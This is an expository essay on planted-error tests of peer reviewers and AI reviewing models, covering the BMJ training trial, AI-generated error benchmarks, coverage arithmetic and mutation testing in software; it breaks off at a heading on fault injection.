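# Errors that cannot be planted: what known-answer tests of reviewers leave untested

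## How a planted-error test works

A planted-error test measures how well a reviewer finds mistakes. The tester adds errors to a piece of work, gives it to a reviewer who does not know where the errors are, and counts how many the reviewer reports. In the 1990s, medical editors ran such tests on their peer reviewers, the outside experts who advise a journal on whether to publish a manuscript. AI researchers have since used the method to test language models, which now review scientific papers in large numbers.

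A planted error is one the tester put in, and a natural error is one the author made unintentionally. The test measures how a reviewer handles planted errors, but anyone relying on the reviewer cares about natural ones. A good score is therefore useful only if the reviewer's performance carries over to natural errors, and how far it does is open to argument.

### The procedure

The tester, which may be a person, a team or an AI system, starts with work it believes to be sound, usually a published paper. The tester edits the work to introduce errors while keeping the text natural, and records every change in a list that later serves as the answer key. Only some kinds of error suit this method.

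Checklists are a convenient source of errors to plant. *Mentored peer review of standardized manuscripts as a teaching tool for residents*, a trial of reviewer training for junior doctors, planted ten errors in each of five manuscripts by breaking published reporting guidelines, including CONSORT, which sets out what the report of a randomized trial should contain.

Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, had language models do the editing instead. The models read the source text of 30 recent papers in astrophysics and machine learning and proposed errors of four types (citations, numbers, mathematics and general issues) at three grades of severity. For example, a subtle mathematical error might flip the sign of a minor term, and a blatant numerical error might make percentages add up to more than 100. A program discarded edits that failed a mechanical check.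 The team spread each paper's errors, normally twelve, over three copies, so that each copy had at most four and the density of errors stayed closer to that of a real paper.

The reviewer then receives the altered text without the list. Testers differ in how much else they disclose. *Peer review* (Martyn, 2011), an imaginary conversation between a medical journal's editor and Socrates, recounts an early test at the journal. The journal sent a paper with eight planted errors to about 400 reviewers and told them only afterwards what it had done. A few felt tricked and wrote angry letters.

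Last comes the matching. Reviewers write in free prose, and somebody has to decide whether a remark that the two groups look uneven counts as finding the faulty randomization on the list. Human raters can do this, or a panel of AI models voting by majority, as in the test that Zubeldia and colleagues ran. The result is the catch rate:

catch rate = planted errors that the reviewer reported ÷ planted errors in the work

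### Known answers and false alarms

With natural errors, the denominator of that fraction is unknown. To say that a reviewer found 60% of the errors in a manuscript, somebody must know all of them, and expert work seldom comes with a list of its errors. A second expert's opinion does not supply one. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) surveys the literature and reports that reviewers of the same manuscript agree only weakly. When one reviewer reports a fault that another does not, the disagreement alone cannot show whether the fault is real. Planting an error avoids this problem because the tester knows the error is there. The tester can also send an identical text to hundreds of people, or to a dozen AI systems, so that differences between manuscripts do not affect the comparison.

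A reviewer who objected to every sentence would have a catch rate of 100%, so a fair test should also count false alarms, meaning reported errors that are not errors. These are hard to count because the answer key lists only the errors the tester planted, not those already in the paper. If a reviewer reports a fault that is not on the list, it may be a false alarm, or it may be a natural error that the author, the original reviewers and the tester all missed. Finding out requires a competent review of the original paper, which the tester had hoped to avoid.

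Zubeldia and colleagues addressed this by also giving each AI reviewer an unaltered copy of every paper. They sorted the definite complaints about these copies into confirmed issues, false alarms and ambiguous cases, using AI judges for some types of complaint and computer checks for others. For most systems, fewer than 10% of these complaints were judged false, but the share depended heavily on the type of complaint. Pooled over the stronger systems, false alarms made up 30% of complaints about mathematics in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning, compared with 3% for general issues. Part of that gap may arise because it is easier to show that an equation holds than that a loosely worded criticism is mistaken.

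Many testers do not measure false alarms. For example, *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) reports a test with 100 errors planted in ten psychology papers. It acknowledges that AI reviewers are prone to false alarms but does not measure them.

### The BMJ trial

The *BMJ*, a general medical journal, ran a large test of this kind on its own reviewers. In *Effects of training on quality of peer review*, Schroter, Black and colleagues (2004) tested whether a short course makes people better at reviewing, using planted errors as one measure. Of the 1,256 reviewers they assessed, 609 agreed to take part (a later analysis counts 607).

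The team took three published papers, each reporting a randomized trial of a way of organizing clinical work, such as keeping medical records, so that reviewers from any specialty could follow them. They removed the authors' names, changed the titles and locations, and planted nine major and five minor errors in each paper. All the reviewers assessed the first paper. One group then attended a one-day workshop, another received a self-teaching package, and a control group got no training. The second paper followed two to three months later, and the third about six months after that.

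Two researchers counted the major errors that each review mentioned, without knowing the reviewer's name or group. Their counts agreed closely, at 0.91 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Pairs of editors who graded the same reviews for general quality reached only 0.65. The closer agreement on error counts is a fair argument for counting planted errors.

In *What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008), reviewers found on average 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third, or 29%, 30% and 33%. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* reports similar catch rates, between a quarter and a third, in other controlled trials. The 2008 study's averages by group, out of nine, were as follows.

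| | All reviewers | No training | Workshop | Self-teaching package |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paper 1, before training | 2.58 | similar | similar | similar |
| Paper 2 | 2.71 | 2.13 | 2.96 | 3.14 |
| Paper 3 | 3.0 | 2.71 | 3.18 | 3.37 |

Training helped a little at first. On the second paper, trained reviewers found up to one more major error than untrained ones. On the third, the gap was smaller, and it was no longer statistically significant once the researchers adjusted for each reviewer's starting level and the number of comparisons. Cochrane's *What are the benefits of training peer reviewers?*, a systematic review of such trials, reports 3.25 errors found out of nine with training and 2.7 without, and rates the certainty of this evidence as low. The evidence comes from one study of 418 reviewers, apparently this same trial at its third paper. The result is more discouraging because the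 course taught people to appraise randomized trials, and all three test papers reported randomized trials.

The small rise from the first paper to the third may partly reflect dropout. Reviewers who left after the first paper had found fewer major errors in it than those who stayed (2.11 against 2.67), so the later averages come from a better set of reviewers.

All fourteen errors planted in each paper were methodological. Reviewers most often found biased randomization. In a randomized trial, chance decides which participants get which treatment, so that the groups start out alike. If something other than chance decides, a difference at the end may have nothing to do with the treatment. Over 60% of reviewers who recommended rejecting a paper identified this error. Among those who did not recommend rejection, the share was below 40% on every paper. Reviewers least often found errors about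 the study's context, the kind that Schroter and colleagues say editors should least expect reviewers to catch.

Reviewers may not report every error they notice, so a catch rate of 30% doesn't prove that the other 70% went unseen. One reviewer in the earlier eight-error test, whose letter was printed in Times Higher Education, had told the journal that the paper contained a number of fatal flaws, listed three of them and offered to look further if asked. On a strict count, he could have scored at most three out of eight. Schroter and colleagues concede that some of their own reviewers may also have stopped once they had found enough to justify rejecting a paper.

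The reviewers' recommendations fit that reading. The editing left the papers so poor that rejection was the right advice. For the second paper, 76% of untrained reviewers recommended it, while naming on average about two of the nine major errors. Trained reviewers recommended it more often, 92% with the self-teaching package and 84% after the workshop. But every paper in the trial had been spoiled, so a reviewer who rejects everything would have been right every time. These percentages therefore cannot show whether reviewers could tell good papers from bad.

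Other circumstances could have made reviewers either more or less likely to find the planted errors. The reviewers knew that the papers were part of a study, which may have made some careless and others more thorough. A few searched the literature and found the published originals. Some of these reviewers assumed the papers were good because they had been published, while others guessed that someone had tampered with them and looked harder.

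The trial's planted errors included biased randomization, a conceptual error in the study's design that correcting a single figure would not repair. The early test that Martyn describes also included errors of interpretation. The common complaint that testers plant only typing slips and wrong digits is therefore mistaken. However, biased randomization is a very well-known fault. It has a name, courses in critical appraisal teach it, and a tester can write it into a methods section in a few words.

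### From the score to trust

The disputed inference is that a reviewer who catches planted errors will also catch the errors that matter in work nobody has tampered with. It has some merit, because someone who reads closely enough to notice a biased randomization is probably reading the rest of the paper closely too.

A little arithmetic shows what the inference takes for granted. Call the kinds of error represented among the planted ones the covered kinds, and let *u* be the uncovered share, the fraction of natural errors that belong to no covered kind. If a reviewer catches a proportion *a* of the natural errors of covered kinds and a proportion *b* of the others, then

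catch rate on all natural errors = (1 − *u*) × *a* + *u* × *b*

A planted-error score can estimate *a* only if the planted errors are about as hard to find as natural errors of the same kinds. It does not estimate *u* or *b*. Suppose a reviewer scores 90% and catches natural errors of the covered kinds at the same rate, but 40% of natural errors are of other kinds. The reviewer's true catch rate could be anywhere from 54% to 94%. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* acknowledges both gaps in its own test: its planted errors may not resemble those in real papers, and nobody knows how often each type of error occurs in real papers. The full equation also gives every error equal weight, so a missed typo counts as much as a missed flaw that invalidates the study.

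People also reason from low scores. An editorial summarized in the NHS's *Effect of revealing authors conflicts of interests in peer review* cites the *BMJ* trial as one of its reasons for calling the value of peer review questionable. That argument is weakened by the possibility that a reviewer stops looking after finding three fatal flaws, but it depends less on *u*. If reviewers overlook most of the gross faults in a plain report of a trial, we would need a special reason to expect them to do better on obscure ones. We can't similarly infer from a high score on familiar faults that reviewers would catch unfamiliar ones.

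Slight evidence suggests that reviews can handle errors within a study well but errors in its underlying beliefs poorly. In *Assessment of Errors in Peer Reviews Published With Articles in The BMJ*, Arthur graded the published reviews of 12 articles on a five-point scale for each kind of error. The median was 4.5 for errors within the study and 2 for errors in its underlying beliefs, such as the belief that the diagnostic categories were sound or the outcome measure appropriate. The sample is tiny, and the scales rest on Arthur's own view of what a reviewer should question.

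Three kinds of error raise doubts about the inference. A flawed framing is a conceptual error in the question, the measure or the assumptions behind the whole work. For example, a trial of a new record-keeping system might measure how completely doctors fill in the forms rather than whether patients get better care. Every line of such a paper can be correct, and experts may disagree over whether the choice was an error at all. An omission is something relevant that the work leaves out, such as an earlier trial with the opposite result, so there is no faulty sentence for a reviewer to point at. An unanticipated error is of a kind that the testers did not think of when they made the test, though it may be obvious once someone has seen it. A single fault can belong to more than one of these kinds, but each kind needs a different remedy. Testers who agree on what counts as a bad framing might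 still plant one, and they can create an omission by deleting a paragraph, but they cannot deliberately plant a kind of error they have not thought of.

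## What an error must be like to be planted

To plant an error, a tester has to think of it, create it by editing a sound original, establish that the result is an error, and hide that it was planted. All four conditions are easy to meet for a wrong digit but hard to meet for a conceptual error. Flawed framings, omissions and unanticipated errors each make a different condition hard to meet.

### The four conditions at work

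*FLAWS* (Xi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) is a good example because it targeted conceptual errors. Two language models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, wrote the errors for 623 papers from the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning. Heavy filtering left 713 pairs, each a paper with one planted error.

Testers usually begin with a list of error types, but Xi and colleagues didn't use one because they thought any such list would have gaps. A model read each paper, listed its main falsifiable claims, and invented a mistake that would undermine each one. One of the papers was about reviewers who collude by bidding to review each other's submissions. In the original, a bid doubles the score that matches a reviewer to a paper. Gemini rewrote the formula so that a bid adds 0.1. The new formula looks reasonable, but the study reports that colluders were assigned to 30% of their partners' papers,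 and a bonus this small would seldom get them that many.

This method still has to meet the first condition, because it can plant only errors that a model comes up with. The model is told to produce mistakes that the paper's authors might realistically have made. GPT-5 later sorted all but about 60 of the 9,105 valid errors into six categories, though a category as broad as "error in assumptions" could include almost any error.

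To plant an error, the model returned the passages to replace and their replacements, and a program swapped them in. Some errors needed several replacements to keep the paper consistent. A reviewer who reports a genuine fault in the original paper gets no credit, so the original has to be sound. The main assurance of this was that the conference had accepted the paper.

To check that the edits were errors, the team asked a fresh copy of the same model whether each one introduced a real fault or only pointed out an existing weakness. The copy rejected fewer than 1% of them. Human researchers who examined 59 finished errors from each model were stricter, accepting 53 of Gemini's and 57 of GPT-5's. Some of those they rejected restated an assumption or pointed out a limitation the paper already had. Other testers make this condition easier to meet by choosing errors that nobody could dispute.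 *Beyond Imitation* (2026) plants contradictions, partly because they clearly define what the reviewer should find. Zubeldia and colleagues kept to objective faults with a definite location and did not cover whether a paper was novel or significant.

Hiding the errors took the most work. The instructions forbade edits that flatly contradict a neighbouring sentence, and the human checkers found no visible signs of editing. The models discarded errors that they judged too easy, then searched the altered papers for the rest, and the team threw out any that the models found. Only 39% of Gemini's errors and 7% of GPT-5's survived. Using recent papers also reduced the chance that a reviewing model had seen the original in training.

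Some faults planted in computer code are easy to recognize as planted. *Evaluating Synthetic Bugs* (2022) describes a "realism gap" between planted bugs and those that programmers write. Planted code may, for example, use variable names that are obviously machine-generated. In *BuggyMLE* (2026), a collection of bugs planted in machine-learning programs, the bugs rated least realistic are open sabotage, with made-up comments to justify them. A reviewer can catch such bugs without understanding the program.

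Five models then searched the 713 papers. Each could name up to ten suspect passages, in order of seriousness, and scored a hit if any of them matched a passage affected by the error, even if the model's explanation was wrong. GPT-5 did best, with a hit rate of 39.1% for ten passages and 9.0% for its first choice alone. These figures describe models from 2025 on errors that one model had already missed, so they are weak evidence about planted errors in general. GPT-5 found 44.0% of Gemini's errors and 30.9% of its own. The other models also did worse on GPT-5's errors, perhaps because GPT-5 had filtered them more strictly.

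### Where the doubtful kinds fail

An unanticipated error fails the first condition by definition.

Omissions often fail the second condition, although testers can plant some of them. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* tested reviewers with errors from a list of 62 categories, including some made by deleting key clauses. But deletion can remove only what the original authors wrote. The more worrying omissions are considerations that never occurred to them, so there is no sound original to cut them from. A tester who notices such a gap has found a natural error and can use the paper as it stands. The instructions that Xi and colleagues wrote also require that a reader be able to identify the error from the text alone, which rules out a paper whose only fault is to ignore an earlier study with the opposite result.

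Flawed framings fail the third condition, and there is some direct evidence of how. Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues (2026), in *Tampered ML*, built 1,858 pairs of experiment proposals. One proposal in each pair follows a published machine-learning paper, and the other is a copy with a methodological flaw edited in. The reviewer has to pick the sounder one. The automated checks enforce much the same four conditions: for example, the edit must change the experiment that someone would run, and nothing in the wording may give away the altered version. Claude Opus 5 chose correctly in both orders of presentation for 77.9% of pairs, where guessing would give 25%. (Memory was no safe shortcut. One model misremembered the source paper and chose the flawed design because it "matched".)

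People with graduate training in machine learning then checked 210 items, and from their verdicts Ebadian and colleagues estimate that 86% of the benchmark is valid. In most of the rejected cases, the checker agreed that the edit changed the method but not that it made the experiment clearly worse. The edit looked like a legitimate alternative, a trade-off, or a problem only under unstated assumptions. Checkers accepted 93% of the items that at least two of three strong models had got right, but only 66% of the hard ones, which all three had got wrong.

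So the third and fourth conditions conflict. A glaring error is easy to establish but hard to hide, and as testers make their errors subtler, more of them become matters of opinion. Whether a framing is wrong is often a matter of opinion to begin with. Ebadian and colleagues point out that some design choices may be impossible to settle without running both experiments. Framing errors also fit the second condition poorly. The median edit in this benchmark changed 2% of the text, whereas a decision about what to measure usually affects the whole paper.

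### The arithmetic of coverage

Suppose natural errors fall into kinds, numbered *k*. Let *p*ₖ be the share of natural errors that belong to kind *k*, *q*ₖ the share of planted errors of that kind, and *r*ₖ the proportion of errors of that kind that the reviewer catches. The test measures

score = Σ *q*ₖ *r*ₖ

and the user needs

true catch rate = Σ *p*ₖ *r*ₖ

Both are averages of the same catch rates, *r*ₖ, with different weights. Even assuming the same *r*ₖ for both is generous, since AI reviewers in *RTLReviewBench* (2026) missed 28 of 504 real bugs in hardware designs but only 9 of 504 bugs planted in the same designs.

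The weights matter whenever a reviewer is better at some kinds of error than at others. GPT-5.5 and Claude Code, an AI agent that can run programs, tied at 61% in the astrophysics half of the test by Zubeldia and colleagues. Both had similar, long reviewing instructions. That half of the test had nearly equal numbers of four types of error. The last two columns below show the two systems' totals recalculated for papers in which one type makes up 70% of the errors and the others 10% each.

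| | Citations | Numbers | Mathematics | General | Total as tested | If 70% numbers | If 70% general |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 18% | 80% | 76% | 73% | 61% | 72% | 68% |
| Claude Code | 27% | 91% | 71% | 56% | 61% | 79% | 58% |

Claude Code leads by 7 points with one mix of error types and trails by 10 with the other. Each type had only about 45 errors, so the exact gaps are uncertain, but reviewers that tie on the test can still perform differently in use.

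Doctors call this problem the spectrum effect. Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016) explain in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* that a diagnostic test developed among people at high risk of a disease will typically detect a smaller proportion of cases in a lower-risk population. The medical name for a catch rate is sensitivity, and *An ontological analysis of medical Bayesian indicators of performance* objects that the usual definition is incomplete because it does not name the population. A reviewer's catch rate is likewise incomplete if it does not name the population of errors. The mix of planted errors can also be accidental. Implementation errors made up 24% of the valid errors that GPT-5 wrote for Xi and colleagues, but 6% of those left after filtering.

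A user who knows how often each covered kind occurs in nature can correct for the mix by reweighting. Call the result *C*: the catch rate on covered kinds, weighted as they naturally occur. This is the *a* of the earlier formula. Since *b*, the catch rate on uncovered kinds, could be anything from 0 to 1,

(1 − *u*) × *C* ≤ true catch rate ≤ (1 − *u*) × *C* + *u*

If *C* = 0.9 and *u* = 0.2, the true rate lies between 0.72 and 0.92. The two bounds always differ by *u*, whatever the score.

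Statisticians use the same worst-case bounds when part of a data set is missing. *AI-Generated Measurements for Identification and Inference with Missing Data* (2026) shows that the width of these bounds grows in proportion to the missing share, and that nobody can narrow them without further information or assumptions. Planting more errors of the same kinds doesn't narrow them. It reduces sampling error, which *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) emphasizes is a fundamentally different problem. A tester who plants ten thousand errors instead of a hundred will know the catch rate on each covered kind much more precisely, but the gap will still be *u*.

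These bounds are pessimistic. According to *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023), the statistician Cochran tried the idea on surveys in 1953 and abandoned it because the results were often too conservative. A reviewer who catches 90% of familiar errors will probably catch some of the rest, but that is an extra assumption and needs its own evidence. In *Evidence-Grounded Auditing of Identification Assumptions in Climate-Policy Causal Evaluations* (2026), an AI system built on GPT-4o, now an old model, caught 86% to 91% of the flaws that testers wrote into a text and 45% of the flaws of omission. If the uncovered errors in the example were as hard to catch as those omissions, the true rate would be 0.72 + 0.2 × 0.45 = 0.81.

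The test cannot measure *u*, because *u* depends on which errors authors make, and the tester chooses which errors to plant. Two fields could have papers that are equally easy to plant errors in, even if every natural error belongs to a covered kind in the first field and only half do in the second. The same reviewer could score *C* = 0.9 in both, but the true catch rate would be 0.9 in the first and anywhere from 0.45 to 0.95 in the second. To estimate *u*, somebody has to collect natural errors and see how many fit the covered kinds, as researchers have done with real faults in software.

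### Can a tester plant any error that someone describes?

The idea that some errors are impossible to plant faces a logical objection. Any example of such an error would describe it, and a tester who has the description can plant it. The class of unplantable errors therefore seems to have no members.

The objection is weak against flawed framings and omissions, since describing an error satisfies only the first condition. Experts can describe a disputed framing in detail and still disagree about whether it is a mistake. The objection is stronger against unanticipated errors, because the first condition is the only one they necessarily fail.

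The eighteenth-century philosopher George Berkeley similarly argued that nobody can conceive of a tree that no one is conceiving of, because anyone who tries is already conceiving of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to George Berkeley* gives the reply that a person can conceive of something she is not thinking of right now, even though she needs a present thought to do it.

*Reasoning About Knowledge of Unawareness Revisited* (Halpern and Rêgo, 2009) formalizes the distinction. Under the usual assumptions of its logic, an agent can never know that she is unaware of a specific fact, because thinking about the fact makes her aware of it. But the logic also has sentences of the form "there is some fact such that ...", which let her know that there are facts she is unaware of. The paper's example is a family doctor who knows that specialists are aware of things that could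 improve a patient's treatment and that she is unaware of herself. Likewise, nobody can correctly think "this is an error I have not thought of" about a particular error, but the thought "there are errors I have not thought of" may well be true.

The remaining claim is about a particular tester at a particular date, since another tester may already know the error and the same tester may learn of it next year. Rathke (2026), in *Knowing that you do not know everything*, proves that a rational agent who discovers something new can conclude that her earlier knowledge was incomplete, but cannot tell whether her present knowledge is complete. Suppose she knew that she was in a situation beyond her knowledge. That situation would have to lie both outside what she knows, because knowledge is true, and inside it, because she knows the logical consequences of what she knows. This is a contradiction,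 so she cannot know that she is in such a situation. (The result does not apply to the family doctor, because her logic can express the existence of an unknown fact, which Rathke's simpler model does not.) A tester who adds a newly discovered kind of error to a test therefore learns that the old version had a gap, but not whether the new version has one.

Whether an error can be planted depends on the tester and the date, so an error that is unplantable only because nobody has thought of it may become plantable later. This also means that critics of a test cannot give a current example that all testers have missed. They can only argue that researchers have made errors that nobody had described at the time, and that the present is probably no different. This argument can suggest how likely a gap is, but not what is in it. The decision-makers modelled in *Unintended Consequences* (2026) are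 in the same position. They know that they are unaware of something, and can guess how likely a surprise is and how much it would matter, but they cannot predict what it will be.

The argument also depends on the field. Where researchers seldom describe a new kind of error, unanticipated errors may add very little to *u*, and a critic who cites them has a weak case against the test. In a young field, where researchers are still discovering the typical mistakes, a tester's list could be out of date within a year.

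## How well planted faults stand in for real ones in software

Software has several large collections of natural errors because programmers keep old versions of their code and many record which change fixed which fault, or bug (an error in a program). Researchers can plant faults in the same programs and test how well the planted faults stand in for the recorded ones.

### Mutation testing

Programmers check a program by running it on chosen inputs and comparing the outputs with the answers they expect. A set of these checks is called a test suite, and here it takes the place of the reviewer. Mutation testing measures how well the suite catches planted faults. A tool makes many copies of the program, called mutants, each with one small edit, and runs the suite on every one. The mutation score is the share of mutants that fail at least one test, and it corresponds to a reviewer's catch rate.

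For example, these three lines set the price of a museum ticket:

```
price = 10
if age < 12:
    price = 5
```

One test in the suite checks that a visitor aged 8 pays 5, and the other checks that a visitor aged 30 pays 10. One mutant replaces the 5 with 0, and the first test catches it. A second changes `<` to `>`, and both tests catch it. A third changes `<` to `<=`, which affects only 12-year-olds, so the suite misses it and scores two out of three. The programmer can fix this by adding a test that a 12-year-old pays 10.

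Some edits to a program don't change its behaviour. If ages are whole numbers, for example, no test can distinguish `age <= 11` from `age < 12`. But when an edit does change the behaviour, one wrong output proves it, so it is much easier to show that a planted fault is actually a fault in software than in prose.

### The two assumptions

Real faults are often more complicated than a changed symbol. *Hints on Test Data Selection* (DeMillo, Lipton and Sayward, 1978) proposed mutation testing based on two assumptions. The first is that programmers make mistakes, but "they create programs that are close to being correct". The second, called the coupling effect, is that tests that catch simple faults also catch much more complex ones.

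In *Theoretical and Empirical Studies on Using Program Mutation*, Budd, DeMillo and colleagues (1980) explain what each assumption does. Let *P* be the program and Φ the set of all programs close to it. Suppose a tester has found a set of inputs *D* on which *P* always gives the right output, and that every program in Φ either behaves like *P* on all possible inputs or differs from it on at least one input in *D*.

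If near-correctness holds, either *P* or some program *Q* in Φ is correct. If *Q* is correct, it must agree with *P* throughout *D*, because *P* is correct on *D*. But any program in Φ that agrees with *P* throughout *D* behaves exactly like *P*, so *P* is correct too.

This argument fails if Φ contains no correct program. *P* could then pass every test in *D* and still be wrong.

Φ is usually too large to check in full, so testers check only the simplest edits and rely on coupling for the rest. Budd and colleagues proved that this works for decision tables, simple programs that list yes-or-no conditions and rules for what to do in each case. With 20 conditions and 10 rules, testers need at most 400 well-chosen inputs out of more than a million. However, the proof requires every rule to lead to a different set of actions. Without that restriction, they found eight inputs that caught every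 mutant of one program, but a different program gave the same results as the original on all eight. Coupling can fail even in very small programs, and for ordinary software it has to be measured.

### Are real programs nearly correct?

Studies disagree about how close faulty programs are to correct ones. Ahmed, Stein and colleagues (2021), in *A new perspective on the competent programmer hypothesis*, review two early studies that each sorted one project's faults by hand. One classed about 20% as simple and the other about 85%. Gopinath, Jensen and Groce, in *Mutations*, later compared faulty and corrected code from thousands of projects and found that most real faults were much larger than a typical planted edit. Ahmed and colleagues object that this method overstates the difference between faulty and correct code, partly because about 40% of the reports that programmers label as bugs are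 requests for improvements or other changes.

One study used 1,011 corrected files from 17 Java projects. For each file, a program searched for a sequence of standard edits that would restore the faulty version. With the default edits of a popular mutation tool, it rebuilt 24 of the faulty files exactly, or about 2%. A larger set of edits raised this to 75, or 7%, and partly rebuilt another 717.

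Ahmed and colleagues conclude that near-correctness seems to hold and that the tools lack some important edits. The support is thin, since a partial match most often covered only about 30% of the change. They also left out edits that alter a program's design, which they did not consider small mistakes. Their explanation for the failures is more convincing. Programmers often call a routine they should not have called. Mutation tools are good at deleting and swapping code but poor at inventing it, and to imitate this mistake they would have to pick a plausible wrong routine from everything available.

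### How many real faults have a coupled mutant

A planted fault can be useful if the same tests catch both it and a real fault, even if the two look different. In *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?* (2014), Just, Jalali and colleagues measured how often this happens, using about 230,000 mutants (planted faults) and 357 real faults from five Java programs totaling 321,000 lines of code.

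When developers fix a fault, they usually add a test that would have revealed it. This gave Just and colleagues two test suites for each fault, identical except for that one test. They ran both suites on mutants of the corrected program. If the new suite caught a mutant that the old one missed, they counted the fault as coupled. Otherwise, the mutation score was the same whether or not the suite could detect the real fault.

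By this measure, 262 of the 357 faults (73%) were coupled. Just and colleagues examined the other 95 by hand and sorted them by what a tool would need in order to imitate them.

| Why the fault had no coupled mutant | Faults |
|---|---|
| An existing edit rule is too weak | 25 |
| The rule does not exist but could be written | 7 |
| No suitable rule: wrong algorithm | 37 |
| No suitable rule: code that should not be there | 7 |
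| No suitable rule: call to a similar but wrong routine | 5 |
| No suitable rule: numerical error, such as overflow | 4 |
| No suitable rule: fault depends on context | 4 |
| No suitable rule: broken requirement of a library or routine | 3 |
| No suitable rule: one specific wrong value | 3 |

Better tools could deal with the first 32 faults, for example by swapping two arguments of the same type or leaving one out. The other 63, almost 18% of all the faults, have no obvious remedy.

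Most of these 63 were faults in the algorithm, the program's method of solving its problem, and the developers had to change or rewrite it. As an example not taken from the study, suppose a program tries to pay out a sum in as few coins as possible by always taking the largest coin that fits. With coins of 1, 3 and 4, it pays 6 as 4 + 1 + 1, although 3 + 3 uses fewer coins. Each line does what the programmer intended, and the method gives the right answer for 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 7, 8 and 9. A tester could use those sums to catch all the simple edits to this program and never try 6. A small edit to a program with a correct method would not produce this program.

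One of the numerical faults shows that a conceptual error can also fit on a single line. To find out whether either of two numbers, *u* and *v*, was zero, a mathematics library checked whether *u* × *v* was zero. This is correct in ordinary arithmetic, but if the numbers are stored as 32-bit integers, 65,536 × 65,536 is too large to fit and the stored result is 0. The corrected code checks each number separately.

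The 73% result means that tests which catch real faults often catch planted ones too. The coupling effect is the converse claim, that tests which catch planted faults will catch real ones. A programmer who sees that the suite misses a certain mutant might write a test that catches the mutant but not the real fault. When the new test that caught the real fault ran only code that the old suite had already run, it caught just two more mutants on average, out of hundreds in a typical program, so a suite can miss a real fault with almost no effect on its score.

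A second experiment in the same study tested more directly whether mutation scores correlate with the detection of real faults. Just and colleagues used three tools to generate 35,141 test suites, only some of which detected a given real fault. For 182 of the 194 faults they could analyse, the suites that detected the fault had significantly higher mutation scores, even when the researchers counted only mutants in code that both suites in a comparison ran. This is good evidence that mutation scores can help to rank test suites. For the faults without a coupled mutant, though, the correlation was negligible or negative.

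Earlier studies had used far fewer faults. One that Just and colleagues describe used 38 real faults in a single program and found that mutants were a good substitute for real faults but hand-planted faults were not. A replication with a different mutation tool found only a weak correlation for the same program. The result for hand-planted faults is too narrow to generalize, but it suggests that human judgement does not guarantee realistic errors.

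### Later measurements

Google shows its programmers mutants that their tests miss, as part of the normal review of new code. In *Does mutation testing improve testing practices?*, Petrović, Ivanković and colleagues (2021) took 1,502 high-priority bugs that Google's programmers had recently fixed and checked whether mutation testing could have warned of each one. They looked for a mutant that the tests missed before the fix and the new tests caught afterwards. They found one for 1,043 bugs, or about 70%, close to the earlier 73% even though these bugs came from a different organization and four programming languages.

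Petrović and colleagues then inspected 50 of the bugs without a coupled mutant. They could think of no edit rule that would help with 23 of these. If the sample is typical, such bugs make up about 14% of the total, give or take roughly four points. Examples include subtle faults in a program's configuration and in its higher-level specification, which states what the program is supposed to do. The researchers conclude that mutation testing helps check whether programmers implemented an algorithm correctly, but not whether they chose the correct algorithm.

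They also found that the tests usually caught either nearly all of the mutants in a given line of code or nearly none. A suite's score on a thousand mutants may therefore contain much less information than a thousand independent results would.

Gay and Salahirad used a stricter standard in *How Closely are Common Mutation Operators Coupled to Real Faults?* (2023). They called a mutant strongly coupled only if it failed exactly the same tests as the real fault, for the same reasons. They generated 32,002 mutants for 144 real faults, and 74 of the faults (51%) had at least one strongly coupled mutant. The share ranged from 27% in a compiler to 60% in a mathematics library, so a figure from one project may be a poor guide to another.

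Only about 10% of the mutants were strongly coupled, even though Gay and Salahirad placed them all in lines that developers had changed to fix the fault. A tester who doesn't know where the real faults are would presumably do worse. The 51% may also be somewhat too high, because the study excluded faults for which the tool could not produce any mutants in those lines.

Across these studies, standard edits can exactly rebuild about 2% of real faults, but around 70% of real faults have a coupled mutant. If a kind of fault counted as covered only when a tester had planted a copy of it, the uncovered share would be very large. Test suites still catch many uncovered faults, so the catch rate on uncovered kinds (the *b* of the coverage formula) can be far above zero.

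### Mutants written by language models

Language models can make edits that depend on the meaning of a program, which fixed rules cannot do. Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Boosting LLMs for Mutation Generation*, built a system that searches 130,000 real faults for ones in similar code and shows them to a model as examples. In one case, the system found a fault where a programmer had confused rows with columns. The model then planted the same mistake in a charting program by making it count columns instead of rows.

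Wang and colleagues tested the system on 1,991 real Java bugs. On average, 92.6% of the tests that revealed a real bug also caught at least one of its mutants, compared with 57.9% for an earlier method that also used language models. Part of the gain came from producing more mutants, since the earlier method often returned far fewer than requested. With the largest open model they tried, the two methods produced similar numbers of mutants for one of the two sets of bugs, where the rates were 92.9% for the system and 77.8% for the earlier method.

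It would be a mistake to read this as an improvement on the 73% that Just and colleagues found. In their experiment, the new test had to catch a mutant that all the old tests had missed. Here, any mutant counts, including one so blatant that every test catches it. Wang and colleagues also report a more demanding measure, which compares the tests that fail on a mutant with those that fail on the real bug:

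similarity = tests that fail on both ÷ √(tests that fail on the mutant × tests that fail on the real bug)

The score equals 100% when the mutant and the real bug cause exactly the same tests to fail. The new system averaged 38%, up from 26% for the earlier method, so the typical mutant still behaves quite differently from the bug it is meant to represent. The system also changes only one line at a time, in routines already known to contain the bug. A language model could rewrite a whole routine around a worse algorithm, but this study did not test that.

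A model can also produce faults that fit the gaps in a particular test suite. Kiele (2026), in *Beyond Rule-Based Mutation Testing*, showed a model the existing tests for short programming problems and asked for faults that those tests would miss. In two collections of problems, 87.7% and 79.1% of the resulting mutants passed all the existing tests but failed a more thorough suite. The shares were 12.2% and 23.0% when the model did not see the tests, and 4.4% and 5.7% for a conventional tool.

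The same approach might work for reviewers of prose. A tester who has seen what a reviewer usually reports could plant the kinds of error that the reviewer usually overlooks. But the method requires an existing test suite more thorough than the one under examination, to confirm that each mutant is a fault. It also shows only that the planted faults are hard to catch, not that programmers would make them.

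### Fault injection

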